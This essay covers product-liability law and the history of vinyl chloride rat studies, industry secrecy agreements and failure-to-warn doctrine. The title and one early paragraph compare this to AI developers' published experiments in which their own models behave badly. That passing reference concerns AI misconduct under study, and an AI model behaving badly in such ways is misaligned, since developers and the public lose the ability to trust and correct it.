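# Manufacturers' own animal studies as proof of what they knew: vinyl chloride, PCBs and AI developers' research on their own models

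## What must a plaintiff prove about what a producer knew?

On 14 November 1972, representatives of American and European chemical companies met in Washington at the headquarters of the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), the US industry's trade association. They heard that rats breathing vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC, were getting cancer. The rats had breathed it at 250 parts per million (ppm), half the 500 ppm that US law allowed for workers. *Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues published by the European Environment Agency, describes the meeting using the industry's own papers.

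Chemical producers paid for or received many animal studies in the 1960s and 1970s. When people later fell ill and sued, their lawyers used the studies, along with related letters and minutes, to prove what the producers had known and when. AI developers now run and publish experiments in which their own models behave badly, so plaintiffs could one day use that research against them in the same way. How well this would work depends on what a plaintiff must prove about the developer's knowledge, which varies by type of claim.

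### The two chemicals

Manufacturers link vinyl chloride molecules into long chains to make PVC, which goes into pipes, flooring, cable insulation and food packaging. World output rose from 450 tonnes in 1933 to around 7 million tonnes in 1971, according to figures collected by Soffritti and colleagues. Dow Chemical, Union Carbide and B. F. Goodrich in the United States, ICI in Britain and Solvay in Belgium appear in the record. The most heavily exposed people were workers in the plants that made the gas or turned it into plastic, including those who cleaned the vats. Hairdressers breathed it too, because some hair sprays used it as a propellant until the mid-1970s. The cancer most closely tied to vinyl chloride is angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare tumour of the blood vessels there. *Epidemiological Studies of Vinyl Chloride Health Effects in the United States*, written about 1975, counts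 17 known cases among American workers who turned the gas into PVC.

PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are a family of oily, fire-resistant liquids and resins. From the 1930s until 1977, Monsanto made nearly all the PCBs produced in the United States and sold them as Aroclor. Most went into electrical transformers and capacitors as insulating fluid, and some into paints, sealants and carbonless copy paper. Workers in electrical plants handled them directly. Other people ingested them in food, especially fish, because PCBs break down very slowly and build up in body fat.

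### How a bioassay works

A bioassay is an experiment that exposes animals to a substance, usually for most of their lives, to see whether it causes disease. Experimenters commonly divide rats or mice into groups of about fifty of each sex. One group, the controls, lives in the same conditions without the substance. Each of the others receives a fixed daily dose in its air or feed for around two years. Pathologists then examine the organs under a microscope, including those of animals that died early, and count the tumours. Old rats get tumours even without exposure, so the evidence that a substance causes cancer is an excess of tumours over the controls. That evidence is stronger if the excess grows with the dose.

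The length of an animal study matters as much as the dose. In 1961 researchers at Dow published a study in which rats, guinea pigs, rabbits and dogs breathed vinyl chloride for seven hours a day, at 50 to 200 ppm for six months or at 500 ppm for four and a half months. They found liver damage, but the study was very unlikely to detect cancer because most tumours take far longer than six months to appear in a rat.

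High doses make up for small numbers of animals. Suppose a workplace exposure gives cancer to one person in a thousand, and rats are equally sensitive. Among 10,000 workers, it would cause about ten cancers. In a group of 50 rats, the chance of seeing even one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. An experimenter would need roughly 3,000 rats at that dose for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one tumour, and a single tumour would prove very little. If the dose is high enough to give cancer to one rat in ten, a group of 50 will have about five cases on average, and the chance of seeing none falls to about half of one per cent.

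A plaintiff who relies on a high-dose animal study has to extrapolate from the dose in the cage to the lower one in the factory, and a defendant can reply that a dose large enough to poison an organ may cause tumours that a smaller one would not. The news of November 1972 left much less room for that reply, because 250 ppm was a concentration that workers could lawfully breathe. (The advisory limit, which had no legal force, had come down to 200 ppm in 1971.) The plaintiff would still have to extrapolate from rats to humans.

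### The elements of negligence, and where foreseeability enters

People sue for injuries under tort law. In the United States this is mostly judge-made state law, and it varies considerably between states, as RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* explains. The basic claim is negligence, which has four elements. The plaintiff must show that the producer owed a duty of care to people in her position, and that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable producer would. She must also show causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was closely enough related to the danger that made the conduct careless (proximate cause). Finally, she must show damage, meaning an actual injury that money can compensate.

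Knowledge is not on that list, but it matters to foreseeability, the idea that nobody should be liable for an accident that no one could have predicted. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on injuries by autonomous AI agents, describes the same dispute over foreseeability in duty, breach and proximate cause in US law. Plaintiffs describe the risk in general terms, while defendants describe the particular chain of events and call it too novel to foresee. In a chemical case, the plaintiff would say that the producer could foresee liver damage from the gas. The defendant would say that it could not foresee this rare cancer, in a human being, at this concentration. An animal study helps the plaintiff by making the foreseeable harm more specific, though how specific depends on which diseases the animals developed.

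### Known, or should have known

The most important claim here is failure to warn, in which the plaintiff alleges that the seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell those at risk. Courts take much of its wording from the Restatements, summaries of the common law written for them by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Comment j to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts requires a seller to warn of a danger if the seller has knowledge "or by the application of reasonable, developed human skill and foresight should have ..." of it.

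The two halves of that sentence correspond to two kinds of proof, actual and constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is what people in the company knew, and a plaintiff shows it with the company's own reports and memos. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats the company as knowing because a reasonable expert in its position would have found it out. Notice is a lower threshold than either. A company has notice when it has information that should alert it to a danger, whether or not anyone has proved the danger. For example, three sick rats might put a company on notice well before anyone could claim to know that the chemical causes cancer.

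The leading statement on constructive knowledge is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeals court decision applying Texas law. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of the resulting diseases before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The court pointed to expert testimony that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935, and it held each manufacturer "to the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must keep up with the science, and courts presume that it has done so. It must also test its product in proportion to the danger, and may not wait for outsiders to discover the danger. None of the defendants had ever tested the effect of its insulation on the workers who used it,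 so Borel's side had no company study to show the jury and won on constructive knowledge instead.

The newer Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability keeps the same structure. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their omission leaves it not reasonably safe. Comment m adds that a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". In principle, a producer therefore gains nothing by declining to test, but a plaintiff who relies on tests that nobody ran has to persuade the court that they would have found something. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants, the highest court of Massachusetts agreed with the defendants that inadequate testing is not a separate ground of liability. It cited an earlier decision that treated inadequate testing as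 irrelevant unless a test would have yielded useful information.

Producers answer these claims with the state-of-the-art defence, evidence that nobody could have discovered the risk with the scientific knowledge available at the time of sale. Some courts once refused to hear it, reasoning that strict liability, which makes a seller responsible for a defective product however careful it was, makes the seller's knowledge irrelevant. The California Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for warnings in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), because nobody can warn of something unknowable. Massachusetts, one of four states that the Restatement's reporters had listed as judging warnings by hindsight, abandoned that rule in the 1998 implant case. In most of the country, therefore, a plaintiff with a warning claim must prove that the danger was known or knowable when the product was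 sold, whether she labels the claim negligence or strict liability.

### What a company's own study adds to a published one

Even when published articles already bind a manufacturer, its private studies are useful evidence, as the implant case shows. Florence Vassallo received her implants in February 1977. The year before, their maker, Heyer-Schulte, had received the report of an animal study that it had partly funded and supplied with miniature implants. In that study, gel from ruptured implants had moved into the surrounding tissue and inflamed it. The gel had also passed Heyer-Schulte's own toxicity tests at seven and thirty days but failed at ninety, and the court found no sign that the company ever repeated the ninety-day test. In March 1976 the company's president rejected a draft warning that escaped gel might have "untoward consequences".

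A plaintiff who relies on a published article must argue that an expert in the field would have read it and seen that it applied to this product. Heyer-Schulte's report was about its own implants, and it had a date and a recipient. The date is essential. The trial judge excluded literature published after 1977 as irrelevant to what the company knew when Vassallo had her surgery, and she applied the ruling to both sides.

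A private study can also help a manufacturer's defense. The California Supreme Court imagined a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted those of other scientists. It might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape a negligence claim, but it would still face strict liability if the scientific community knew of the danger. The reverse case matters for vinyl chloride, where the company has found a danger that outside scientists have not. The California test looks to the best scientific knowledge generally recognized at the time, which does not easily include a result the company kept private. Negligence fits such a result better, because the jury considers what a prudent company holding it would have done. Comment j also covers it, since the seller "has knowledge" of the danger.

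Company studies matter most when the plaintiff wants punitive damages, which juries award to punish. States word the standard differently, but the plaintiff must usually prove that the producer knew of the danger, or recklessly disregarded it, and carried on. Showing that the company should have read an article will rarely prove this. Carl Anderson, the shipyard electrician in the California case, originally sought punitive damages, claiming that the asbestos companies had sold their products with specific knowledge, from scientific studies, of the risk, but he dropped the demand at trial.

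Even good evidence of knowledge can fall short of this standard. The Borel jury found most of the defendants negligent but none of them grossly negligent. In the implant case, the trial judge had evidence of the animal study, the failed test, the rejected warning and 129 complaints of ruptured gel implants from 1976 alone. She found that the company had breached the state's consumer-protection statute, but that its conduct was not "knowing or wilful", which the statute requires for multiplied damages.

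### Why the defendant is rarely the employer

In the United States, a worker poisoned in a factory generally can't sue the factory's owner. Under state workers' compensation schemes, employers pay limited benefits for work injuries regardless of fault, and in return workers give up the right to sue, with narrow exceptions in many states for deliberate harm. So a PVC worker with liver cancer instead sues the company that sold vinyl chloride to his employer, or the trade association through which the producers shared their research. He then has to prove what that company or association knew, which is why letters between companies matter as much as the studies themselves.

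Suppliers and trade associations have different defenses. A supplier can plead that the employer was a sophisticated user, a buyer that already knew the product's dangers and needed no warning. The asbestos makers made a similar argument in 1973, that the insulation contractors were responsible for warning their workers. The Fifth Circuit said that a warning must be reasonably calculated to reach the worker, but that a supplier may escape liability if an intermediary learns of the danger and deliberately passes the product on without a warning. A trade association sells nothing, so it owes no seller's duty. Plaintiffs have to argue that it took on a duty by giving safety advice, or that it conspired with its members to hide the danger. The MCA had given such advice. Its 1954 data sheet, as quoted in the industry document *Vinyl chloride chronology*, described vinyl chloride as posing "no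 other very serious problem" in general handling apart from fire and explosion.

### Notice and causation

A study can help prove notice without helping to prove causation, or the reverse. A report that reached the company can establish notice even if its conclusions later turn out to be wrong. Causation concerns what the chemical did, in general and to this plaintiff, so a report can help prove it only if the report is correct and applies to human beings at the doses they received.

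The judge in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* let the jury consider customers' complaints as evidence of what the company "was being told", but instructed it not to take them as true. To prove causation, the plaintiffs relied on doctors who testified, based on animal research and their own patients, that silicone gel could cause an autoimmune disease, although no study of human populations had established it. The Massachusetts court allowed that testimony. Federal judges in Oregon and Texas had already excluded similar testimony, the Texas judge in a suit against American Heyer-Schulte. A plaintiff without an expert on causation loses, even if she can clearly show that the company had the animal results in its files.

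## What did the vinyl chloride rat studies show, and who paid for them?

Between 1961 and 1975, companies that made vinyl chloride were involved in four sets of animal experiments on it. Dow's toxicologists ran the first, a Solvay physician ran the second, four European producers helped pay for the third, and the MCA commissioned the fourth. Over those years, the reported harm went from enlarged livers to a cancer that was also killing workers.

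### Dow's liver findings, 1961

The 500 ppm limit that Dow's toxicologists were testing came from a single study of guinea pigs in the 1930s. Henry Smyth, a consultant to Union Carbide, noted this in 1959, according to Soffritti and colleagues. The Dow group, led by T. R. Torkelson, exposed its animals to the gas for four and a half to six months. Rats of both sexes had abnormal livers at 500 ppm. At 200 ppm the rabbits' livers were enlarged and looked degenerate under the microscope, and at 100 ppm rat livers were slightly heavier than normal. The group advised that workers should breathe no more than 50 ppm on average over an eight-hour day, and never more than 100 ppm, according to *Vinyl Chloride Toxicology* (Wheeler, 1978), a review by the Union Carbide employee who had chaired the industry's research committee on the gas.

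Other toxicologists drew the opposite conclusion from much cruder work. David Lester's group exposed rats to 20,000 to 100,000 ppm for 15 days to three months. *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production* (Jones, 1977) reports that they saw liver changes in every group and that more than half the animals at the top dose died. Lester's group judged the liver changes unimportant and recommended a limit of 500 ppm. Wheeler wrote that the hygienists who set the advisory limits gave more weight to Lester's work than to Dow's and left the limit at 500 ppm.

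Neither team was looking for cancer. Most factory doctors of the time considered vinyl chloride a mild anaesthetic and a possible explosion hazard. Some workers cooled watermelons and beer in the liquid in summer.

### Viola's rats

The mention of watermelons comes from the notes of Pier Luigi Viola, an occupational physician whom Solvay employed from 1945 to 1980, for many years as director of its company hospital in Tuscany. Zocchetti and Bonetti (2010), in *Pier Luigi Viola e il cloruro di vinile*, published the notes and described how he came to study vinyl chloride. In 1963 doctors found acro-osteolysis, a painful disease that dissolves the bones of the fingertips, at a Solvay factory in Belgium. A few years later Viola tried to produce the disease in animals. He started with monkeys and changed to rats, partly to save money.

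Viola exposed 26 male rats to air containing 30,000 ppm (3 per cent) vinyl chloride, sixty times the limit for workers, for four hours a day, five days a week, for twelve months. *Vinyl Chloride: An Information Resource* (Milby, 1978), a monograph for the US National Cancer Institute, reports that all 17 surviving rats had skin tumours. Seven also had lung tumours and five had growths of bone and cartilage. The 25 control rats had no tumours, but Viola did not state when he killed them, so they may have been too young to have any.

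Viola reported the skin and lung tumours at an international cancer congress in Houston in May 1970 and published the full study a year later in the journal *Cancer Research*. The skin tumours grew near the ears, and pathologists later reclassified them as tumours of the Zymbal gland, a gland in the rat's ear canal that humans do not have. Viola told the Houston audience that his results applied only to rats.

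Industry scientists disagreed about whether Viola had produced the bone disease acro-osteolysis. Duck, of BP, wrote in *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (1975) that Viola had failed to do so and had found cancer instead. M. J. LeFevre of Solvay thought the supposed bone tumours were probably acro-osteolysis.

Accounts also differ on how far Solvay supported the work. Wheeler wrote that Solvay employed Viola to study the bone disease. Felice Casson, who prosecuted Italian chemical executives over vinyl chloride, and the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner say the company obstructed him. They say it refused to pay for his travel or even give him the gas, so he had to turn to colleagues at a cancer institute in Rome. Zocchetti and Bonetti reject this, noting that Viola's notes mention no quarrel with his employer. But Bonetti had succeeded Viola at Solvay, Zocchetti was a consultant to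 the company, and the notes, a few pages of an unfinished book, are weak evidence that there was no quarrel. The dispute matters less for proving what Solvay knew, because on either account its own physician had done the experiment.

Viola had also tested lower doses but had not published the results when about thirty people from interested companies met under the MCA in November 1971. Wheeler recorded the figures in a memo dated 23 November, Union Carbide's *Manufacturing Chemists' Association Occupational Health Committee* (1971). At 30,000 ppm, 65 per cent of the rats had tumours, which matches the 17 out of 26 in the published study. The figure fell to 50 per cent at 20,000 ppm, 25 per cent at 10,000 and 10 to 15 per cent at 5,000. For doses below 5,000 ppm, Wheeler wrote only "some tumors".

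LeFevre told the meeting that about 5 per cent of untreated rats of this strain got tumours. Tumour rates fell steadily as the dose fell, which is good evidence that the gas was responsible at the higher concentrations. The evidence at 5,000 ppm is much weaker. The memo gives no group sizes, but in a group of 26 rats, 5 per cent would be one animal and 10 to 15 per cent would be three or four.

Somebody at the meeting also suggested that one of the 29 impurities Viola had counted in his vinyl chloride must be the real carcinogen. Manufacturers could make the gas from either acetylene or ethylene, which leave different impurities, so the MCA considered testing both kinds. According to the *Vinyl chloride chronology*, Viola had told the MCA that he would not worry about workers who breathed less than 500 ppm. Nobody had yet published a long study at that level. In 1974 Antonio Caputo, one of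 Viola's co-authors, reported tumours in rats at 500 ppm.

### Maltoni's programme at Bentivoglio

By the November 1971 meeting, a much larger study was under way in Italy. Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, had seen abnormal cells in the sputum of vinyl chloride workers. That observation and Viola's rat results led him to begin a series of experiments in July 1971 at a laboratory in Bentivoglio. The Italian chemical company Montedison paid for them together with ICI, Solvay and the French producer Rhône-Progil, and public bodies also contributed. Solvay was therefore helping to pay an outside scientist to check and extend what its own doctor had found.

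The programme eventually used more than 7,000 animals. *Carcinogenicity bioassays of vinyl chloride* (Maltoni and Lefemine, 1974) describes experiments varying the dose, the length of treatment, the route of exposure, and the species, strain and age of the animals. In the central experiments, rats, mice and hamsters breathed one of six concentrations, from 50 to 10,000 ppm, for four hours a day, five days a week. Exposure lasted a year for the rats and 30 weeks for the mice and hamsters.

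Maltoni's staff kept observing the animals after the exposure ended. Some of the rats lived for up to 130 weeks, long enough to show the slow-developing tumours that Dow's study would have missed.

The rats' daily exposure, four hours at 250 ppm, was also only a quarter of what a worker could legally receive in an eight-hour shift at 500 ppm. But the rats' year of exposure covered a large part of their lives, and small animals breathe more air for their weight than people do.

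Maltoni (1976) recalled in *Occupational carcinogenesis* that in August 1972 he and his colleagues realised the rats had kidney tumours and angiosarcomas, in the liver and elsewhere, as well as the ear tumours Viola had reported. American producers learned of the tumours at 250 ppm that November. With longer observation, cancer also appeared at 50 ppm, though the only cases in rats were one liver angiosarcoma and one kidney tumour.

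The mouse experiment showed more clearly how the response changed with dose. The counts below are Maltoni's at 81 weeks, when the experiment ended.

| Vinyl chloride in air (ppm) | Mice in group | Mice with liver angiosarcoma | Mice with lung tumours | Mice with mammary carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 8 | 35 | 13 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 5 | 38 | 8 |
| 2,500 | 60 | 11 | 30 | 9 |
| 500 | 60 | 11 | 38 | 7 |
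| 250 | 60 | 11 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 60 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The number of mice with liver angiosarcomas rose from one at 50 ppm to eleven at 250 ppm. It did not rise further at higher doses, and it was lower at the two highest. The usual explanation is that vinyl chloride does its damage after the liver has converted it into more reactive substances, and the liver can convert only a limited amount in a day. The body expels the rest unchanged. Mice at the highest doses may also have died of other effects before a liver tumour could form. Viola's 30,000 ppm was therefore well above the range in which more gas meant more liver cancer, and scaling his results down in proportion to dose would have underestimated the danger at 250 ppm.

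At 50 ppm, lung tumours were no more common in the mice than in the controls, but mammary carcinomas were as common as at any higher dose, occurring in 12 of 60 mice and none of the 150 controls. In this study, the mammary carcinomas were stronger evidence than the liver tumours that 50 ppm was dangerous.

Maltoni also tested exposures unlike a factory worker's. He gave rats vinyl chloride in olive oil by stomach tube for a year, a test relevant to plastic food packaging, and after 50 weeks one rat on the middle dose had a liver angiosarcoma. Pregnant rats breathed 6,000 or 10,000 ppm for one week, and tumours later appeared in their offspring, so the chemical or something the mother's body made from it had crossed the placenta. Another 89 rats breathed one of these two concentrations for only their first five weeks of life. Within 48 weeks three of them had hepatomas, which are tumours of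 the liver cells rather than the liver's blood vessels.

By 1976 Maltoni was exposing rats to air containing as little as 1 ppm of vinyl chloride, the new legal limit in the United States. The programme produced evidence of cancer at concentrations down to 10 ppm, but the evidence at 10 ppm was weaker than at 50 ppm and above.

### Why the rare tumour counted for more

Eight of Maltoni's 150 unexposed mice had lung tumours, so a lung tumour in any one exposed mouse could be part of the background. None of the 150 had a liver angiosarcoma. If the gas had no effect and eleven angiosarcomas had fallen at random among these controls and the 60 mice at 250 ppm, the chance of all eleven landing in the exposed group would be about one in two million. The single angiosarcoma at 50 ppm was much weaker evidence, because one tumour would land among the 60 exposed mice by chance two times in seven. It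 was still hard to dismiss because the same rare type was turning up at higher doses and in other species.

A cancer's rarity made an excess even easier to detect among workers. Waxweiler, Stringer and colleagues (1976), in *Neoplastic Risk Among Workers Exposed to Vinyl Chloride*, followed 1,294 people at four American plants who had at least five years of exposure and had first worked with the gas at least ten years earlier. Twelve had died of cancers of the lungs and airways, against the 7.7 expected from national death rates. That excess could have been due to chance, although it was more convincing among workers who had started at least 15 years earlier. Many of these men presumably smoked, too. Seven had died of cancers of the liver and bile ducts, against 0.6 expected.

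The contrast is far greater for angiosarcoma alone. Milby gives a background rate of 0.05 to 0.2 new cases per million people a year. The study covered 12,720 person-years, so even at the higher rate one would expect about 0.0025 cases, or one case in 400 groups of this size. Waxweiler's team confirmed eleven cases at the four plants, though not all were in the group of 1,294. All eleven workers had at some time cleaned the reactors, where exposure was heaviest.

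A rare disease also has fewer competing explanations than a disease like lung cancer. Doctors then knew of two other chemical causes of liver angiosarcoma in people, arsenic compounds and Thorotrast, a radioactive liquid that radiologists once injected to make blood vessels show on X-rays. Investigators reviewed some of the early American cases and found no significant exposure to anything else known to poison the liver.

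Maltoni saw angiosarcoma in rats in August 1972, and doctors identified it in a worker at B. F. Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, in December 1973. Maltoni reported that he could see no difference under the microscope between the animals' tumours and the workers'. Infante, Wagoner and Waxweiler (1976), in *Carcinogenic, Mutagenic and Teratogenic Risks Associated with Vinyl Chloride*, wrote that the workers' cancers of the liver, lung and brain could have been predicted from Maltoni's animals. That is fair, but easier to say in hindsight. The same animals also had Zymbal gland tumours, which people cannot get, and nobody in 1972 could be sure which of the rats' cancers would occur in people.

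Wheeler, industry's own reviewer, concluded in 1978 that vinyl chloride was connected in humans with angiosarcoma, a rare tumour, but that nobody had identified any other cancer as specifically caused by it. In the same year, Milby called the evidence conclusive for angiosarcoma, strong for brain cancer and only suggestive for lung cancer. Wheeler had reason to keep the list short because Union Carbide had its own exposed workers, but he was relying on a real weakness in the evidence for other cancers.

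### The MCA's study at Industrial Bio-Test

American producers had been discussing a study of their own since the meeting of November 1971. The plan then was to expose rats for two years and mice for one, with 500 ppm as the lowest dose. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory in Illinois, estimated the cost at $183,000. Some at the meeting thought the study should include lower doses, such as 50 ppm. Others proposed that the government should pay, arguing that it would never shut down an industry of this size even if the results were bad.

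Wheeler estimated that Union Carbide's share of a $100,000-a-year programme would be only about $5,000 a year if every producer joined in. But his committee failed to raise the $350,000 it wanted for animal tests, research on how the body processes the gas, and a survey of deaths among workers. It decided to go ahead with the animal tests and wait for money for the rest. The MCA announced the contract with IBT on 16 March 1973, sixteen months after the meeting and four months after its members had heard about the tumours at 250 ppm. IBT then started late because it was moving and did not have proper facilities ready.

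Wheeler believed in 1978 that faster work would have brought the news of cancer forward by a year at most. That may be right for the American study alone, but it leaves out the European results, which the producers already had and which did not depend on IBT's building.

IBT's final design used lower doses than the one the industry had discussed in 1971. Mice and hamsters breathed 50, 200 or 2,500 ppm for seven hours a day, five days a week, while others served as controls. The middle dose had been the advisory limit for workers since 1971. IBT planned to expose the mice for nine months and the hamsters for twelve, and it also exposed rats.

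M. L. Keplinger and three colleagues published interim results in 1975, after eight months. They had examined tissue from only a few of the mice but reported liver angiosarcomas, lung tumours and mammary tumours at every dose, including 50 ppm, and more of each at higher doses. They saw no tumours in the control mice, but had checked these only with the naked eye. One hamster at 2,500 ppm had a liver angiosarcoma. Milby complained that the report on the control hamsters was inadequate.

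On its own, this study would be weak evidence, and the laboratory later became notorious for fraud in other tests. It was valuable because it repeated Maltoni's result in another country, with a longer daily exposure, and at the American industry's expense. Wheeler himself wrote that the angiosarcomas in the MCA's mice confirmed Maltoni's work. By then Goodrich had reported the deaths in Louisville, and the US government had cut the workplace limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm.

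## Which vinyl chloride producers had the results, and whom did they tell?

Viola's finding of tumours at 30,000 ppm was public from May 1970. The producers kept two other sets of results among themselves for a time: Dow's liver findings, until 1961, and Maltoni's finding of tumours at 250 ppm, from the winter of 1972–73. The evidence for this comes from letters, memos and minutes that companies handed over in later lawsuits. PBS's *The Documents*, a web page that accompanied a television documentary, gives dated extracts from about forty of them. Most extracts are only a sentence or two long, so they are most reliable where the full document, or another account of it, agrees with them.

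### Private warnings, 1959 to 1969

On 12 May 1959 V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow, wrote to the head of industrial hygiene at B. F. Goodrich that he was "quite confident" that 500 ppm of vinyl chloride, the accepted limit, would cause "rather appreciable injury" to anyone who breathed it through the working week for a long period. That November he telephoned Henry Smyth, Union Carbide's consultant, off the record. According to Soffritti and colleagues, Rowe asked for confidentiality until Dow had published. Smyth told Union Carbide's medical director that the gas was "more toxic than has been believed", and that even 100 ppm had changed the weight of animals' organs.

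The findings were secret only until 1961, when Dow published them. From then on every producer had constructive knowledge of them. The letters show that people at Dow, Goodrich and Union Carbide had actual knowledge in 1959 that the limit was too high. But Rowe and Smyth were discussing organ damage, not cancer.

The producers were also discreet about acro-osteolysis, the bone disease that Viola later tried to reproduce. In November 1964 Goodrich asked by letter for workers' hands at another plant to be checked "as quietly as possible" during their other medical examinations. Companies compared cases at a private meeting in June 1966, and the MCA then paid the University of Michigan to study the disease. The Michigan researchers advised enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. In April 1969 the MCA's Occupational Health Committee voted seven to three against accepting their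 report as written. It accepted a version that described the cause as unknown and treated 50 ppm only as a sign of adequate ventilation. The MCA's May 1974 press release, *Vinyl chloride chronology*, omits the vote and mentions only that the researchers recommended 50 ppm.

### The secrecy agreement

By November 1971 the MCA knew that a new European study was starting, but Solvay's representative said at a meeting that he was not free to reveal where. Wheeler warned in his memo on the meeting that publishing Viola's work in the United States could cause "serious problems" for the industry. The 30,000 ppm study was already in print, so Wheeler was probably thinking of the lower doses. A month later the group planning the American research included among its reasons assuring employees that management was diligently seeking the information needed to protect them, and gathering data to defend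 the industry against "invalid claims for injury".

In April 1972 the MCA revised its safety data sheet to include Viola's finding that repeated, long-term exposure to high levels of the gas could give rats malignant tumours. The sheet added that many years of human exposure, often far above the limits of the time, had not shown any cancer in people.

Meanwhile the MCA was asking the European sponsors to share what they were finding. In a letter of 16 August 1972, the sponsors agreed to cooperate if nobody outside a named task group learned anything without their specific consent. The MCA later said this condition was meant to prevent speculation about unvalidated results and to leave publication to the companies that owned the study.

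Kenneth Johnson of the MCA's staff explained the terms to the American members on 19 October in *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group in Washington, D.C* (Johnson, 1972). They should feel "honor bound" to keep the information within their own companies, and could not discuss it even at the Occupational Health Committee, which had recommended the American research. Companies then signed written pledges. EWG, an American environmental campaign group that has published thousands of the industry's papers, counts some 25 signatories among producers and users on both sides of the Atlantic.

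As Johnson described the terms, a company could reduce exposure in its own plants, but the pledge kept it from telling customers why. Most of the people who turned the gas or the resin into products worked for those customers.

### When the Americans learned of 250 ppm

Soffritti and colleagues, who rely on Markowitz and Rosner, say the American companies heard of the 250 ppm result at the Washington meeting of 14 November 1972. In their account, D. M. Elliott of ICI would not discuss the European work until everyone had cleared the note paper from the tables.

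The MCA's chronology gives a later date. An MCA representative visited Europe on 19 and 20 October and returned with Maltoni's test plan, but knew only that the results were surprising. At the November meeting, the Europeans were still withholding their data because the Americans had not agreed to keep them confidential. The Americans agreed in December, "with great reluctance". A delegation visited Maltoni's laboratory on 17 January 1973 and reported to the other companies on 30 January.

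Johnson's memo counts against this version. He wrote in October that an exchange of letters had already confirmed the agreement, and that the November meeting would hear a report on the preliminary findings. A Union Carbide memo marked confidential supports the version. Steele (1972) wrote to Wheeler and a colleague on 5 December, after talking to Carl Dernehl, the company's doctor. He hoped that the MCA's project would show how the hazard varied with concentration and what type of cancer the gas caused, "if any". The pledge allowed members to share the European results inside their own companies, so this would be an odd thing to write if Union Carbide had heard three weeks earlier about tumours at half the legal limit. Wheeler also later recalled that the visitor to Europe had returned with nothing new.

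The safer date for proving knowledge is therefore 30 January 1973, because the industry conceded in its own press release that it knew by then. Company representatives heard that day that rats had tumours of the ear canal, kidney and liver at 250 ppm but none at 50 ppm, and that the European work was of high quality.

### Hair spray and liability

On the same day, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal body that studies workplace hazards and recommends limits, asked the public for information on 23 substances and agents, including vinyl chloride. Soffritti and colleagues say that companies had to comply, but Jones, writing for NIOSH, calls it only a request.

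The companies discussed vinyl chloride in hair spray at the MCA meeting. According to the minutes, they weighed the small value of the aerosol market against "the unlimited potential for product liability claims". They considered withdrawing from the market, but recognised that discouraging the use too insistently might draw "undue and premature attention" to conditions in the factories. Goodrich had calculated in 1969 that hairdressers might breathe as much vinyl chloride as its plant workers, or more. Steele suggested in his December memo that hairdressers might be a better group to examine than chemical workers. He also wanted a list of Union Carbide's exposed employees compiled "quietly" and kept for future use.

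An internal Ethyl Corporation memo dated 5 February gives the clearest evidence of what the companies thought of Maltoni's results. According to the memo, everyone had agreed that the results "certainly indicate a positive carcinogenic effect" above, or perhaps at, 250 ppm. If anyone asked, MCA staff would say they knew of Viola's work. Dow was considering telling its customers to tighten their operations, "in the interest of self-protection", because it expected a much lower limit.

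On 13 February a Union Carbide writer explained why aerosols worried the companies more than factories did. Workers' compensation laws limited what a producer owed its own employees, but a company selling the gas for spray cans had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". The companies then left the aerosol market without a public explanation. EWG quotes an Allied Chemical paper that lists "orderly withdrawal from market, without explanation" among the options. EWG also says that suppliers told the larger can-fillers in person. Withdrawal protected hairdressers from new exposure but did not inform them of the exposure they had already had.

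### The letter of 26 March

Some companies wanted to involve the government, for mixed reasons. A confidential Dow memo of 5 March said that the industry needed data "to refute, or to explain" the European results. It argued that officials who helped design the tests would be committed to the outcome.

On 26 March the MCA wrote to executives at the sponsoring companies, asking them to approve a presentation to the government. PBS quotes what appears to be the copy sent to Conoco, which mentions a "moral obligation" not to withhold significant information about health at work. The MCA would treat silence as consent. Only two companies replied, one in favour and one against.

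Union Carbide's *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects* (1973) is a memo Wheeler wrote on 31 May about what the companies had said ten days earlier, when they met to discuss the presentation. He noted that the March letter "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the companies did not publish the information or at least give it to the government, a condition that is easily lost when people quote the memo. The letter was written in favour of disclosure, and it was dangerous because it proved that the companies knew they had something to disclose. Wheeler also recorded the view that the companies should have gone to NIOSH a year earlier if the European results were not going to be part of the presentation.

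Torkelson of Dow chaired the discussion. He pressed David Duffield, the ICI doctor representing the Europeans, to get permission to use their interim data, but reluctantly agreed to wait until 1 July. An MCA paper of 21 May advised members not to bring up the European project, though they "could not deny" knowing about it if asked. On 15 June four MCA representatives went to Brussels, where the Europeans agreed to release their data to the US government.

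According to Wheeler, the companies discussed several items for the presentation and left them out:

- Dow had found eight cancers among a limited group of exposed workers, against 4.2 in the comparison group. If 4.2 was the number Dow expected, chance alone would produce eight or more about six times in a hundred.
- Union Carbide and Allied insisted on removing all references to aerosols. Their reason was that the use was minor and exposed no workers "except for beauticians and can fillers".
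- The group dropped a recommendation to limit exposure to 50 ppm, because the government tended to cut such figures by a factor of ten. The companies would offer to stay within 200 ppm and work towards lower levels.

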